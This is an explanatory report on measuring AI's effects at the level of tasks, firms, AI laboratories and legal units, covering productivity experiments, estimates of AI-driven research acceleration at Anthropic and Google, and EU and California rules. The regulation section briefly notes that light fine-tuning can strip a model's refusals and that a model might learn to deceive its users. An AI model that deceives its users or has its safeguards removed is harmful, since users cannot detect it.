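Software development leaves records at each stage, so researchers can trace a gain from one stage to the next. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, and compared those who had started using AI tools with similar developers who had not.

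Eastwood reports in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* that tools that complete lines of code raised coding activity by 40%. Adding agents that work alongside the developer brought the increase to 140%, and adding agents that work unattended brought it to 180%. But the number of projects rose by only 50%, and releases by 30%. The researchers did not estimate the effect of unattended agents on releases, because those agents cannot release software themselves, so 140% is probably the fairer comparison for the 30%. By the bottleneck formula, those two figures would fit coding taking up about 40% of the work behind a release.

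Demirer and colleagues describe the link between AI and human effort with an elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one input can make up for a shortage of another. It is zero for left and right shoes. Their estimate is 0.25. To see what that means, let A be the AI's contribution and H the human effort, both starting at 1 and equally important. The standard formula for output is then

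Y = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

where the exponent −3 comes from (0.25 − 1)/0.25. Doubling A alone raises output by 21%, and increasing A without limit raises it by no more than 26%. Doubling both doubles it. The equal weights are only for illustration, but with an elasticity this low, human effort sets a limit whatever the weights.

The number of new apps released rose in four app stores, but total downloads and reviews did not. User demand, a limit outside the firms, does not grow just because developers write apps faster.

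### An experiment with 515 start-ups

*Mapping AI into Production* (Kim, Kim and Koning, 2026) reports an experiment with 515 young companies in a start-up programme at the business school INSEAD. The experiment tested whether firms fail to benefit from AI because of a "mapping problem", meaning that they do not know where in their work to use it.

A computer assigned the firms to two groups. The researchers' registered plan, *AI and Early Stage Venture Formation* (2025), describes how the assignment was made separately within sets of firms that were alike in continent, commercial progress and previous use of AI. The details below come partly from *ai adoption fails when firms cannot map it to work*, a summary of the full paper.

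| | Control group (260 firms) | Treated group (255 firms) |
|---|---|---|
| Access to AI | About $25,000 in credits and tools, including leading models | The same |
| Technical training | Three hours a week | The same |
| Mentors and pitches to investors | Yes | Yes |
| Weekly one-hour workshop | General entrepreneurship, such as defining customers and testing ideas | Case studies of firms that had reorganised their work around AI |

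One case study described a company that used AI to build several prototypes at once, and another described a company that had automated all eight steps of collecting customers' payments. The case studies did not teach founders how to write prompts. The researchers followed both groups through weekly reports for about ten weeks.

| Outcome | Treated group compared with control group |
|---|---|
| Uses of AI found | 2.7 more (44%) |
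| Tasks completed | 12% more |
| Launched a product | 4.7 percentage points more likely |
| Gained paying customers | 11 percentage points (18%) more likely |
| Revenue | 1.9 times as high |
| Outside investment sought | 39.5% less, or about $220,000 |
| Demand for labour | No change |

Both groups used AI about equally for research and writing, but the treated firms used it more for developing products, planning strategy and automating their operations. The treated firms also completed more internal tasks, such as building the product, but not more tasks that involved outsiders, such as interviewing customers.

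Both groups had the same models, credits and technical training, so the experiment measures what a firm gains from knowing more about where to use AI, rather than from having it. Strictly, it compares two kinds of workshop. If the case studies also gave founders better ideas about pricing or made them more ambitious, the results include those effects too.

The gains in revenue and investment were largest at the 90th percentile and above, so the average revenue gain does not mean that a typical firm nearly doubled its revenue. Suppose, as an invented example, that 225 of 250 firms in each group earn $1,000 each, while the other 25 earn $20,000 each in the control group and $46,000 each in the treated group. Average revenue is then $2,900 in the control group and $5,500 in the treated group, 1.9 times as much, although nine firms in ten have gained nothing. The real gains were less concentrated,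 but a founder deciding whether to attend should not expect the average gain. The Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard reports in *Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?* that one firm went from no revenue to $40,000 and four paying customers during the programme.

*The Mapping Problem*, a blog post by a reader of the full paper, reports that firms with more commercial progress or technically trained founders did not gain more from the workshops. That would fit Kim and colleagues' explanation, since those firms would have had an advantage if general skill explained the gains.

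They also estimate that each additional use of AI raised revenue by 26%. This figure spreads the overall effect across the 2.7 extra uses (1.26^2.7 is about 1.9), so it is not separate evidence. It also assumes that the workshops raised revenue in no other way.

The registered plan gives further reasons for caution. Its main outcomes were the number of AI uses, an index of progress and whether the firm was still operating six months later. The paper appeared in March 2026, less than six months after the workshops, which was too early to measure survival. Revenue and demand for capital were secondary outcomes, and demand for capital meant the investment founders expected to seek, not what they raised. The plan also listed 585 enrolled firms, about 70 more than the paper analysed. Those losses would bias the comparison only if the workshops influenced which firms left. Among the firms analysed,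 dropout was 1.6% and similar in both groups.

### Advice for small businesses in Kenya

A field experiment in Kenya varied access to AI, which the start-up experiment held constant. In the five-month study, 640 entrepreneurs received either a standard business guide or a GPT-4-based adviser that they could consult through WhatsApp, according to Delecourt, one of the researchers.

*The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance* reports that generative AI had no detectable average effect on revenue or profit. But businesses that had been doing badly did nearly 10% worse with the AI, while those that had been doing well may have gained over 15%. The two groups asked similar questions and received similar advice, so the researchers attribute the difference to which advice the entrepreneurs followed.

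GPT-4 is now an old model, and a current one might give poor performers fewer suggestions that could hurt them, but firms would still have to judge which suggestions suit their business. The Kenyan entrepreneurs had access without help in choosing, and the start-ups in INSEAD's control group had access and technical training without the case studies. Each experiment suggests that with access alone, much of the result depends on the firm, though the two differ too much in country, model and kind of business for a direct comparison of their results.

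### Seven experiments inside one retailer

*Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (Fang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) examined seven uses of AI at a large online retail platform between September 2023 and June 2024. In each case, the company gave the AI feature to randomly selected consumers or products and kept the existing service for the rest.

A chatbot that answered questions before a purchase had the largest effect, raising sales by 16.3%. AI-written product descriptions and better interpretation of search queries raised sales by about 2–3%. The researchers found no detectable effect in advertising. The four uses that increased sales were together worth about $5 per consumer a year. People bought more often but did not spend more per purchase, and neither returns nor customer ratings got worse.

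An effect of AI is always relative to what the firm did before, so these differences are not a ranking of the AI's abilities. Consumers without the chatbot had nobody to ask. The search feature replaced a system that already used machine learning, and in most of the other cases AI replaced human work. The same chatbot would probably have added less at a shop with helpful staff.

The experiments tested seven applications within one firm, not the firm as a whole. Managers chose the uses they thought most promising, so the results do not represent everything a retailer might try. Sales also do not measure profit, let alone the net value of the AI's work. In the one experiment that randomised products, some of the gain may have come from buyers who would otherwise have bought another product on the same platform. If so, the company's total sales rose by less than the measured gain.

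### A fall before the growth

Effects can also change over time. *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025) combines US Census Bureau surveys of manufacturers for 2017 and 2021 with nearly a decade of business records. The AI studied was mostly predictive, such as software that finds defects in photographs of products, and the data predate the spread of today's language models.

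Plants that used more AI were at first less productive. An increase of one standard deviation in AI use was associated with 1.33% lower total factor productivity (output relative to all inputs together). A second method gave a loss of about 44%. It uses an instrumental variable, which is assumed to affect a firm's productivity only by influencing whether the firm adopts AI. The estimate applies only to marginal adopters, whose decision could have gone either way, and McElheran and colleagues do not consider it typical. It also depends on the assumption about the instrument, which needs close examination when the estimated loss is this large.

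The early losses came with signs of disruption, including more half-finished goods, more spending on robots and fewer workers. At older plants, about half of the loss was linked to abandoning structured management practices that had worked well. Early adopters later grew faster on average. Among younger plants, one standard deviation more AI use was associated with about 2% higher labour productivity growth between 2017 and 2021. Economists call this dip and later rise in performance a J-curve.

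The later growth is an average for firms that survived, so it overstates what a firm could expect when it adopts AI. Still, the age difference helps to reconcile these losses with the start-ups' gains, because a company with five employees has few routines to disrupt. A ten-week experiment at an old factory could easily measure only the initial losses.

### Which designs support causal claims

*How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) found that US public companies with ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's product for large organisations, were larger and more valuable than those without it and spent relatively more on research. If these companies also earn more per employee, they may have done so before they bought the software, and a simple comparison with other companies could credit the AI with an advantage they already had.

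Random assignment deals with this problem because the groups differ at the start only by chance. The claim it supports depends on what researchers randomly assigned and to whom.

| Study | What varied at random | What the comparison supports |
|---|---|---|
| Merali | Whether a worker had AI, and which model | The effect of AI on separate tasks |
| Kim and colleagues | Which workshops a start-up attended | The effect of learning where to use AI, for firms that already have it |
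| Delecourt | Whether a small business had an AI adviser or a guide | The effect of access to AI advice on that business |
| Fang and colleagues | Which consumers or products had an AI feature | The effect of one application on sales at one retailer |
| Demirer and colleagues | Nothing | The effect on developers, if the matched developers were really alike |
| McElheran and colleagues | Nothing | The effect on marginal adopters, if the instrument is valid |
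| Codreanu and colleagues | Nothing | What scientists believe about their own work |

Only the start-up and Kenyan experiments randomised whole firms and measured their results. Even these experiments tested some firms while most of their competitors carried on as before. A start-up that wins customers from a rival raises its own revenue without raising the industry's. When every firm adopts the same tools, much of the advantage may disappear or go to customers through lower prices.

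### Whether firm performance measures AI capability

One objection to using firms as evidence about AI is that these studies seem to have measured management and markets, and very little of the AI's capability. The INSEAD start-ups had the same models but very different revenues. The Kenyan entrepreneurs received similar advice, and whether they did well depended on how they used it. App developers released more but gained no more users.

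Castellacci (2026), in *From the firm- to the application-level*, states the objection more precisely. A firm may use a purchased chatbot, a forecasting tool and a system of its own, all for different purposes, and a figure for the firm averages over them. Even the measured share of firms that use AI depends on the survey question. When a survey asked US firms whether they used AI to produce goods or services, 7% said yes, but 17% reported using it in some business function. Castellacci therefore proposes studying individual applications and building measures for firms from them.

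That would help to explain why estimates for firms vary so much. But AI's effect on a firm may not equal the sum of the effects of its individual applications. The start-ups' case studies were about rearranging whole sequences of work, so an evaluator who examined one application at a time could miss the benefit. AI can also affect plants that don't use it. McElheran and colleagues estimate that, in companies with several plants, labour productivity at plants without AI was 40% higher if other plants in the company used it. This estimate also relies on an instrumental variable and needs the same caution.

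A firm's results measure the joint capability of the firm and the AI it uses. Castellacci describes how the consultancy KPMG connected an assistant sold by the software company SAP to its own records of past software migrations, including 200,000 pages of internal documentation. Coding errors reportedly fell by half, and consultants reported saving about 90 minutes a day. KPMG's competitors can buy the same assistant but not the records, and KPMG had no quick way to use all its records before it had the assistant. The improvement therefore can't be divided between the assistant and the records, just as an agent's score can't be divided between the model and its harness.

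Other researchers also attribute the gains to the combination of AI and the firm using it. Babina, He and Jiang (2026), in *Canaries in the Gold Mine*, trace productivity gains from AI to lasting knowledge that a firm acquires by working with the technology. Cho, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Adopting AI in Practice Does Not Guarantee the Productivity Boost*, multiply AI's contribution by a factor between 0 and 1 for how well a firm's hierarchy and incentives suit its use. At 0.9 for hierarchy and 0.5 for incentives, less than half of the potential gain remains. The factor is theoretical and nobody has estimated it, but it explains why a better model might do nothing for a badly organised firm.

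A disappointing result at a firm is weak evidence that the AI was incapable. A gain is more informative because, if firms randomly assigned access to a model do better than firms without it, the model was at least good enough for how they used it.

### Separating the parts

To learn how much a better model would add, researchers would have to vary both the model and the organisation in the same experiment. Suppose some firms get an older model and others a newer one, and half of each group gets the case studies while the other half gets the general workshops. The invented figures show average revenue, with the lowest set to 100.

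| | General workshops | Case studies on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Older model | 100 | 120 |
| Newer model | 105 | 160 |

The newer model adds 5 for firms that attended the general workshops and 40 for firms that studied the cases. The difference of 35 is the interaction between model and organisation. Researchers who ran a trial with only general workshops would conclude that the newer model was hardly worth having. The INSEAD experiment compared workshops among firms with access to the same leading models, so it corresponds to one row of this table. The Kenyan experiment compared an AI adviser with no AI among firms without special guidance, so it resembles one column.

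The obstacle is the number of firms needed to estimate the interaction. It is a difference between two differences, each based on half the firms, so its standard error is twice that of a simple comparison between two halves of the same sample. Matching the precision of the 515-firm experiment would take about 2,060 firms, and detecting an interaction smaller than the effect of the workshops would take more. Using revenue as the outcome makes this harder because a few very successful firms can dominate any group.

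A cheaper design would assign the workshops to whole firms but vary the model within each firm, as the retail platform did with its AI features. Each retailer's chat service could send half its customers to the older model and half to the newer one. Differences between retailers would then largely cancel out when researchers compared the models, and they could see whether the gap was wider at firms that had attended the case-study workshops. This design would measure the model's effect on customers under the firm's current organisation, but not the effects of changes a firm makes only once all its work runs on the better model, such as closing a department or starting a new product line. To measure those, researchers would still have to assign models to whole firms and follow them for years.

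## AI laboratories and the speed of AI research

An AI laboratory uses its own product to build the next version. AI is speeding up the laboratory's research if the laboratory is progressing faster than it would have without AI. Both rates of progress describe the laboratory rather than the model. Two laboratories with the same model could gain very different amounts from it if one had spare chips for testing ideas and the other had a long queue for them.

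If a new model scores much higher than the last one, the laboratory has made progress, but the score alone cannot show whether AI agents, new staff or a larger training run caused the improvement.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" in Google DeepMind's own research. "End-to-end" here means the whole process, from the first idea to a better model. The report also found that AI was automating some components of the work while humans remained involved.

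### From one task to the whole laboratory

Evidence on this question comes from measures at several levels, and a high value at one level can leave the next one open.

| Measure | What it describes | What a high value leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Success on research-engineering tasks | An agent | Whether such tasks take up much of the laboratory's time |
| Share of code that AI writes | The laboratory's code | Whether anyone needed all of that code |
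| Share of code changes made without human steering | The laboratory's way of working | Whether coding was holding the research back |
| Rise of a capability index | The laboratory's successive models | Whether AI, people or chips caused the rise |

In the NanoGPT speedrun, a research-engineering task, volunteers compete to train a small language model as fast as possible on standard hardware, changing only the training method. According to The Decoder, METR used it to compare agents with people by measuring the cost of running the AI, the chips for experiments and human working time in dollars. People spend about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. Such a test measures how productive an agent is once somebody has chosen the problem and defined success, but choosing the problem is much of the job in a laboratory.

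*Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (Decrypt, 2026) reports that AI wrote most of Google's production code, but a person steered or contributed to about 88% of code changes, leaving about 12% that AI made alone. The two findings are compatible. If an engineer describes a change, an agent writes 300 lines and the engineer corrects two of them, AI has written nearly all the code, but a person has steered the change.

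Neither share measures the speed of research. The share of code written by AI also goes up when agents write programs that nobody would have bothered to write before. A commenter on Redwood Research's blog similarly objects to measuring the "fraction of work done by AIs", because having AI changes which work a company does.

### From more code to faster research

In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company adds that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

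In a note that METR (2026) published in July, Thomas Kwa estimated what eight times as much code would mean for researchers. Suppose they spent half their time coding before AI, and the other half on work such as designing experiments. In the simplest model, both halves matter equally and the researchers' output rises by a factor of

8^½ = 2.83

If AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code, the factor falls to between 2.33 and 2.66. If AI uses twice as many lines as a person would for the same function, the real increase in code is fourfold and the factor is 2. Some of the extra code may also be barely useful, which would lower the factor too. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions and conclusion.

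Even researchers who work 2.83 times as fast do not make the laboratory progress 2.83 times as fast, because they need chips to test their ideas and to train the final model. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, sets out the steps. Progress comes partly from larger training runs and partly from better methods, which get more capability out of the same computation. Finding better methods takes both labour and experiments. If these are equally important, multiplying labour by L multiplies the rate of discovery by √L. With w as the share of normal progress that comes from better methods, and computing power growing as before, the laboratory's speed relative to normal is

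speed = w√L + (1 − w)

The table takes w as one half.

| Labour speeds up by | Better methods arrive faster by | The laboratory progresses faster by |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.41 | 1.21 |
| 2.83 | 1.68 | 1.34 |
| 4 | 2.00 | 1.50 |
| 9 | 3.00 | 2.00 |
| 12 | 3.46 | 2.23 |

On these assumptions, if AI doubled the productivity of every researcher at Google, the laboratory would progress only 21% faster. Anthropic's eightfold increase in code would correspond to 34% faster progress. Extensive automation can therefore occur with little overall acceleration, which is broadly consistent with the bottleneck formula.

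### How a capability index works

A laboratory needs some measure of overall progress to detect an acceleration. No single benchmark will do for long, because models eventually get nearly everything right. An index such as Epoch AI's avoids this by combining many benchmarks. Its S-shaped curve gives a model's expected score on each one as

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and a is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. Software finds the values of C, D and a that best fit all the known scores at once. Models that took different tests can share a scale as long as the tests overlap enough.

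The evaluator then plots the best models' capabilities against time. If research has sped up, the line should get steeper and stay steeper for several models. One model far above the line might be the start of a new trend or a one-time jump.

Decrypt reports that Google's internal index had risen at a steady rate. The more individual models' scores scatter around the trend, the larger the acceleration that could go undetected. Suppose an index usually rises 10 points a year, and individual models typically score about 2 points above or below the trend. With five models spread evenly over a year, the 95% confidence interval for that year's slope is about ±5 points. Progress would have to be about 1.5 times as fast as before to be detectable, so the 21% gain in the table above would be too small to detect.

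AI could also be contributing a lot to research even if the index rises in a straight line. Cotra points out that each improvement takes more work to find than the last, and that laboratories used to compensate by hiring and buying more chips. If hiring slowed and agents made up the difference, the index would keep rising at its old rate instead of slowing.

Computing power causes the opposite problem, because it can make the line steeper without any help from AI agents. More chips allow larger training runs and more experiments, which lead to better methods. Argon scored above Google's trend, which Google attributed to more computing power and organisational investment. Google may well be right, but the score would look the same if AI agents had caused it.

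Epoch AI used public data to test whether progress on four measures of capability had changed pace. Three measures fitted best with separate trends for reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, and for other models. The trend for reasoning models was two to three times as steep. The fourth measure showed no acceleration. Epoch could not attribute the change to a single cause, because developers had also begun to use more computation for each answer and more reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) within the same few months.

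Revenue growth makes the causes even harder to separate. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the revenue of leading AI companies other than Google grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in 2026. Higher revenue pays for more chips, so better models can speed up later progress through sales even if they don't help researchers.

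### The estimate for Anthropic

The strongest evidence of an acceleration concerns Anthropic. METR staff spent eleven weeks there between August and October 2026, examining internal data and holding about fifteen interviews. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the figures, which compare progress since October 2025 with the earlier trend, mainly using Anthropic's own version of Epoch's index.

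| Analysis | Speed relative to the earlier trend |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's index, main estimate | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index under other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

METR gives two possible reasons why the figure is lower when all developers' models are included. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than others. The estimate also depends on which Anthropic models are included. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could suggest a single jump at Claude Mythos, with no lasting change of pace. Adding recent internal models raised the estimate from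 about 1.7 to about 1.9.

These figures measure the acceleration from all causes. METR's guess is that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors probably influenced its start in late 2025. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its "AI 2027" scenario, used METR's assessment to estimate the part due to AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, put AI's contribution at a factor of 1.7. Crediting AI with 80% of the excess over the old speed gives almost the same answer:

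1 + 0.8 × (1.9 − 1) = 1.72

The result is sensitive to both inputs. If AI still accounts for 80% of the excess, a total speed of 1.3 gives a factor of 1.24, and a total speed of 3 gives 2.6. If the total speed is 1.9 but AI accounts for only half of the excess, the factor is 1.45.

Outsiders can examine the argument about the index, but they have to take the 80% figure for AI's share largely on trust. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

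Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, provides a partial check by estimating how much faster researchers would have to work to double the pace of progress. They would have needed to work four to nine times as fast at first, and perhaps ten times as fast by now, because the easier improvements run out sooner. Anthropic's staff informally report a factor of about 12, which is close to this estimate, but such reports are unreliable. When METR (2026) surveyed people about their use of AI tools, they reported working a median of three times as fast, but the value of their work rose by a median factor of only 1.4 to 2. In May, METR (2026) judged that an earlier staff survey by Anthropic provided little evidence about overall risk, partly because of its small sample and the way it framed the questions. If the true factor is 4 instead of 12, the table above gives an overall speed of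 1.5.

Lifland and colleagues also forecast when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. All of them now expect this to happen in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. In one method, they take thousands of possible futures from an existing simulation and keep only those in which AI is speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 in November 2026. The median date in the remaining futures is February 2027.

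This filter treats an uncertain estimate as if it were known. Before METR's assessment, even the most aggressive version of the simulation gave a speed-up that large less than a 4% chance. Such an unlikely result may mean that the simulation was wrong, as Lifland and colleagues suspect, but it could also mean that the estimate is too high. Their simpler extrapolations do not use the filter and give dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028. Several of these also use data from Anthropic, so their agreement is weaker support than it appears.

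Anthropic's own account was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the company's public report in August said AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Readers could not tell from this whether the factor was close to 2 or only 1.2. In the unpublished version of the report, Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version.

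### Kavukcuoglu's statement

Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, seemed to contradict the October finding in an interview published on 29 November. *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026) reports that he called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities. AI systems were helping scientists design, train and debug new models. *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Kavukcuoglu did not claim that the process runs on its own.

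The statement deserves weight because the head of a laboratory can see evidence that outsiders cannot. It also came later than the safety report. Google released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November, starting with Argon, and AI may have contributed more to the later ones.

But both statements could be true, even of the same model. If agents now do work that would otherwise have needed more staff, AI can be a major factor in a laboratory's gains even though those gains arrive at the usual rate. The faster launch schedule is not strong evidence of faster research either, because a laboratory can release several variants of one advance within weeks. Faisal describes the four models as balancing speed and depth differently.

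Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement* (2026) states that AI agents already control part of the computing resources for developing the next Gemini models. If these agents choose which experiments get the chips, some of the benefit of their better choices will look like the benefit of more computing power.

### What a laboratory would have to record

The contribution of larger training runs is the easiest to isolate, because a laboratory can repeat a training run. It could train models with last year's methods at both last year's and this year's scale, and do the same with this year's methods. The figures below are invented index scores.

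| | Last year's computing power | This year's computing power |
|---|---|---|
| Last year's methods | 100 | 104 |
| This year's methods | 108 | 115 |

More computing power alone adds 4 points and better methods alone add 8. The remaining 3 arise because the new methods work better at a larger scale, so they can't be attributed to either cause alone. The full-scale run with old methods would be expensive, but a laboratory could run the same comparison on smaller models if it assumed that the results carry over to larger ones.

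The harder step is to divide the 8 points for better methods between human labour, AI labour and experiments. For each research project, the laboratory would need to record:

- the hours people spent on it, including time spent directing agents and checking their work
- which AI models worked on it, how much they did and how many chips it took to run them
- the computing power its experiments used
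- how much the resulting method reduced the computation needed to reach a given capability.

An evaluation of a laboratory should list the chips that run agents separately from those that run experiments, because the same chip can do either job. If a laboratory moved half its chips from experiments to agents, it would have more AI labour and run fewer experiments with the same total computing power. Index scores should also cover all models, including unreleased ones, because leaving those out changed the trend at Anthropic.

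Much of this information already exists. According to a passage from METR's assessment that Mowshowitz quotes, Anthropic gave METR scores for internal models and data on computing power for different kinds of training. Bot Mutiny adds headcount and AI usage. But these records cannot separate the effects of causes that increase together. If a laboratory doubles its chips, hires more people and improves its agents in the same year, many different estimates of how much each contributed will fit the data.

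The laboratory could separate the effects of better agents and more chips by randomly assigning projects to use either its newest agents or last year's, then randomly giving half the projects in each group extra chips for experiments. Comparing the methods that the four groups found would show what each resource adds and whether each makes the other more useful. Randomly varying the number of staff as well would show the effect of human labour.

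The design has weaknesses. Researchers talk to each other, so an idea from a project with the newest agents would soon reach the rest. A few discoveries may account for most of a year's progress, as a few start-ups accounted for much of the revenue gain in the INSEAD experiment, so even a hundred projects might give an unclear answer. The other projects would still use last year's agents, so the comparison would miss whatever those agents were already contributing. A laboratory racing its competitors would also have to keep its best agents away from half its projects. It might accept that for a fortnight at a time, which is long enough to measure how fast people finish experiments but probably too short to show whether they find better methods.

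## The units that laws and safety thresholds apply to

Researchers can change their unit of analysis if it doesn't suit the question, but legislators have to choose one in advance because companies need to know whether a law covers them. Current AI rules place duties on the developers of models, on the sellers and users of applications, and on whole companies. Many of these rules also rely on proxies. For example, a law may judge how dangerous a model could be by the computing power used to develop it.

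### Three roles in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act gives separate duties to the provider of a general-purpose model, the provider of a system built on it, and the deployer, which is the organisation that uses the system. Suppose a software firm builds a recruitment tool on another company's language model, and an online retailer uses the tool to rank job applicants. The Act classes this use as high-risk, and all three companies have duties.

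| Role | In the example | Main duties | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider of the model | The language model's developer | Document the model, inform firms that build on it, respect copyright and summarise the training data | 2 August 2025 |
| Provider of the system | The software firm | Manage risks, check the quality of the data, make human oversight possible and show compliance before selling the tool | 2 December 2027 |
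| Deployer | The retailer | Follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the tool, keep its logs and tell applicants about it | 2 December 2027 |

The duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them to December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. The amendment also banned "nudification" apps from 2 December 2026, regardless of which model they run on.

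The model's developer therefore has duties under the Act, but the other two companies do not yet have the duties listed in the table. If the tool ranked women below equally qualified men, applicants would have to rely on older laws against discrimination.

Developers of the most capable models must also assess systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect their models from theft. The Act presumes that a model belongs to this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations (single calculations such as a multiplication). The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, points out that the underlying definition refers to the most advanced models of the day, not a fixed figure. The European Commission can change the threshold as algorithms and hardware become more efficient.

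A company's role can also change. The retailer would become a provider if it sold the recruitment tool under its own name. A firm that trains an existing model further can become the provider of a new model, and the Commission's guidelines set the threshold at a third of the computing power used to train the original. Much less training than that can remove a model's refusals, so the amount of extra training is a poor guide to how much the model's behaviour has changed.

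### Responsibility for an application

Courts and regulators have to draw the same boundary after something has gone wrong. A Shanghai court convicted the developers of AlienChat, an AI companion app, of producing obscene material. According to Sun and colleagues, the court blamed the developers and not the model because it found that the parts they had added had elicited the obscene replies.

An expert could test that causal finding by comparing harnesses, running the same model with and without the developers' instructions. If obscene replies appeared only with the instructions, the result would support the court's finding. If they appeared in almost any companion app built on the model, the model's developer would look more responsible. Both could be responsible, since the same instructions might not have produced obscene replies from a more cautious model. A court can ask who knew about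 the problem and could have prevented it, without having to divide the effect between the model and the instructions.

Sun and colleagues describe another case in which the legal remedy may have applied to the wrong unit. In 2023 Italy's data protection authority banned ChatGPT over how OpenAI had collected and used personal data to train GPT-3.5. OpenAI restored the service after giving users more information, but personal data may have remained in the model, where changes to the service could not remove it.

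Companies can also use the boundary to defend themselves. Clearview AI sold a facial recognition system trained on up to three billion images. When regulators objected on privacy grounds, the company argued that its algorithm was a neutral model, separate from the database of faces. Clearview can still operate in most of the United States but not in the EU, Canada or Australia, although Sun and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to privacy law.

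### The argument for regulating companies

Some lawyers and policy researchers would avoid the boundary altogether. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that laws on the most advanced AI should mainly cover the large companies that develop it, not particular models or uses. Their argument has six premises:

1. Training compute, the number of operations used to train a model, is becoming a worse guide to what the model can do. OpenAI's o1 did better when it reasoned for longer, which takes computing power after training. The much smaller o1-mini beat many leading models at mathematics and programming.
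2. Training compute is also hard to define. Regulators would have to decide whether to count failed training runs, the production of artificial training data and any learning after release.
3. A law that applied only to models with dangerous properties would work badly. Experts disagree about how to measure such properties, which may emerge during training, and developers would have a reason not to look for them.
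4. Some risks do not come from any one model. A company might let a foreign government steal its research secrets, overlook a saboteur on its staff or run hundreds of small models together.
5. Rules on use come too late for some risks and cover too many people. Users can seldom tell whether a model has learned to deceive them. Meanwhile, a Texas bill might have required an employer to write an impact assessment before advertising a job on social media.
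6. The companies at the frontier are few and change slowly. Ball and Ramakrishnan count five to ten in the United States, and suggest identifying them by annual spending of more than $1 billion on AI research and development.

The fourth premise most strongly supports regulating companies in particular. The first three could also support a better model threshold, but no model threshold would require a company to vet its staff.

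The proposal also avoids the question of when a modified model becomes a new one. A company could report at regular intervals on dangerous capabilities in any of its models, and report major decisions in between. Reporting would not depend on whether the company called a change a new model, an update or a new harness.

One objection is that a company could split its spending among subsidiaries to stay below $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already have ways to treat companies under common control as one, and that evasion would be obvious in such a small industry.

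One objection to a law for the largest companies is that dangerous capabilities may spread to developers behind the frontier. If a developer with a budget of $50 million could build a model that helps people make biological weapons, the law would not cover that developer. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that they have no very good answer to this. They argue only that the largest companies would still need rules of their own, because new kinds of risk will probably appear there first.

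Spending is itself a proxy, and defining it raises some of the same problems as defining computing power. For example, if an engineer works on both a language model and an advertising system, an accountant would have to decide how much of the engineer's salary counts. Spending also does not distinguish a careful company from a reckless one. Ball and Ramakrishnan claim only that legislators can track the largest companies more easily than they can track changes in the technology.

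### California's combination

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, combines a model threshold with a company threshold. According to a National Law Review summary, a "frontier developer" has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, and a "large frontier developer" also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, including its affiliates' revenue. Counting affiliates makes it harder for a company to avoid the law by splitting up.

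Every frontier developer must publish a report when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. Large developers must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and inform the state about risks from their internal use of models. Ball and Ramakrishnan had described this kind of hybrid, in which a single model above a threshold brings a company's wider activities under the law, and considered it a sensible intermediate step.

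The legislature narrowed the bill before passing it. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, amendments raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, excluded models below the computing threshold and removed a requirement for independent audits that would have started in 2030.

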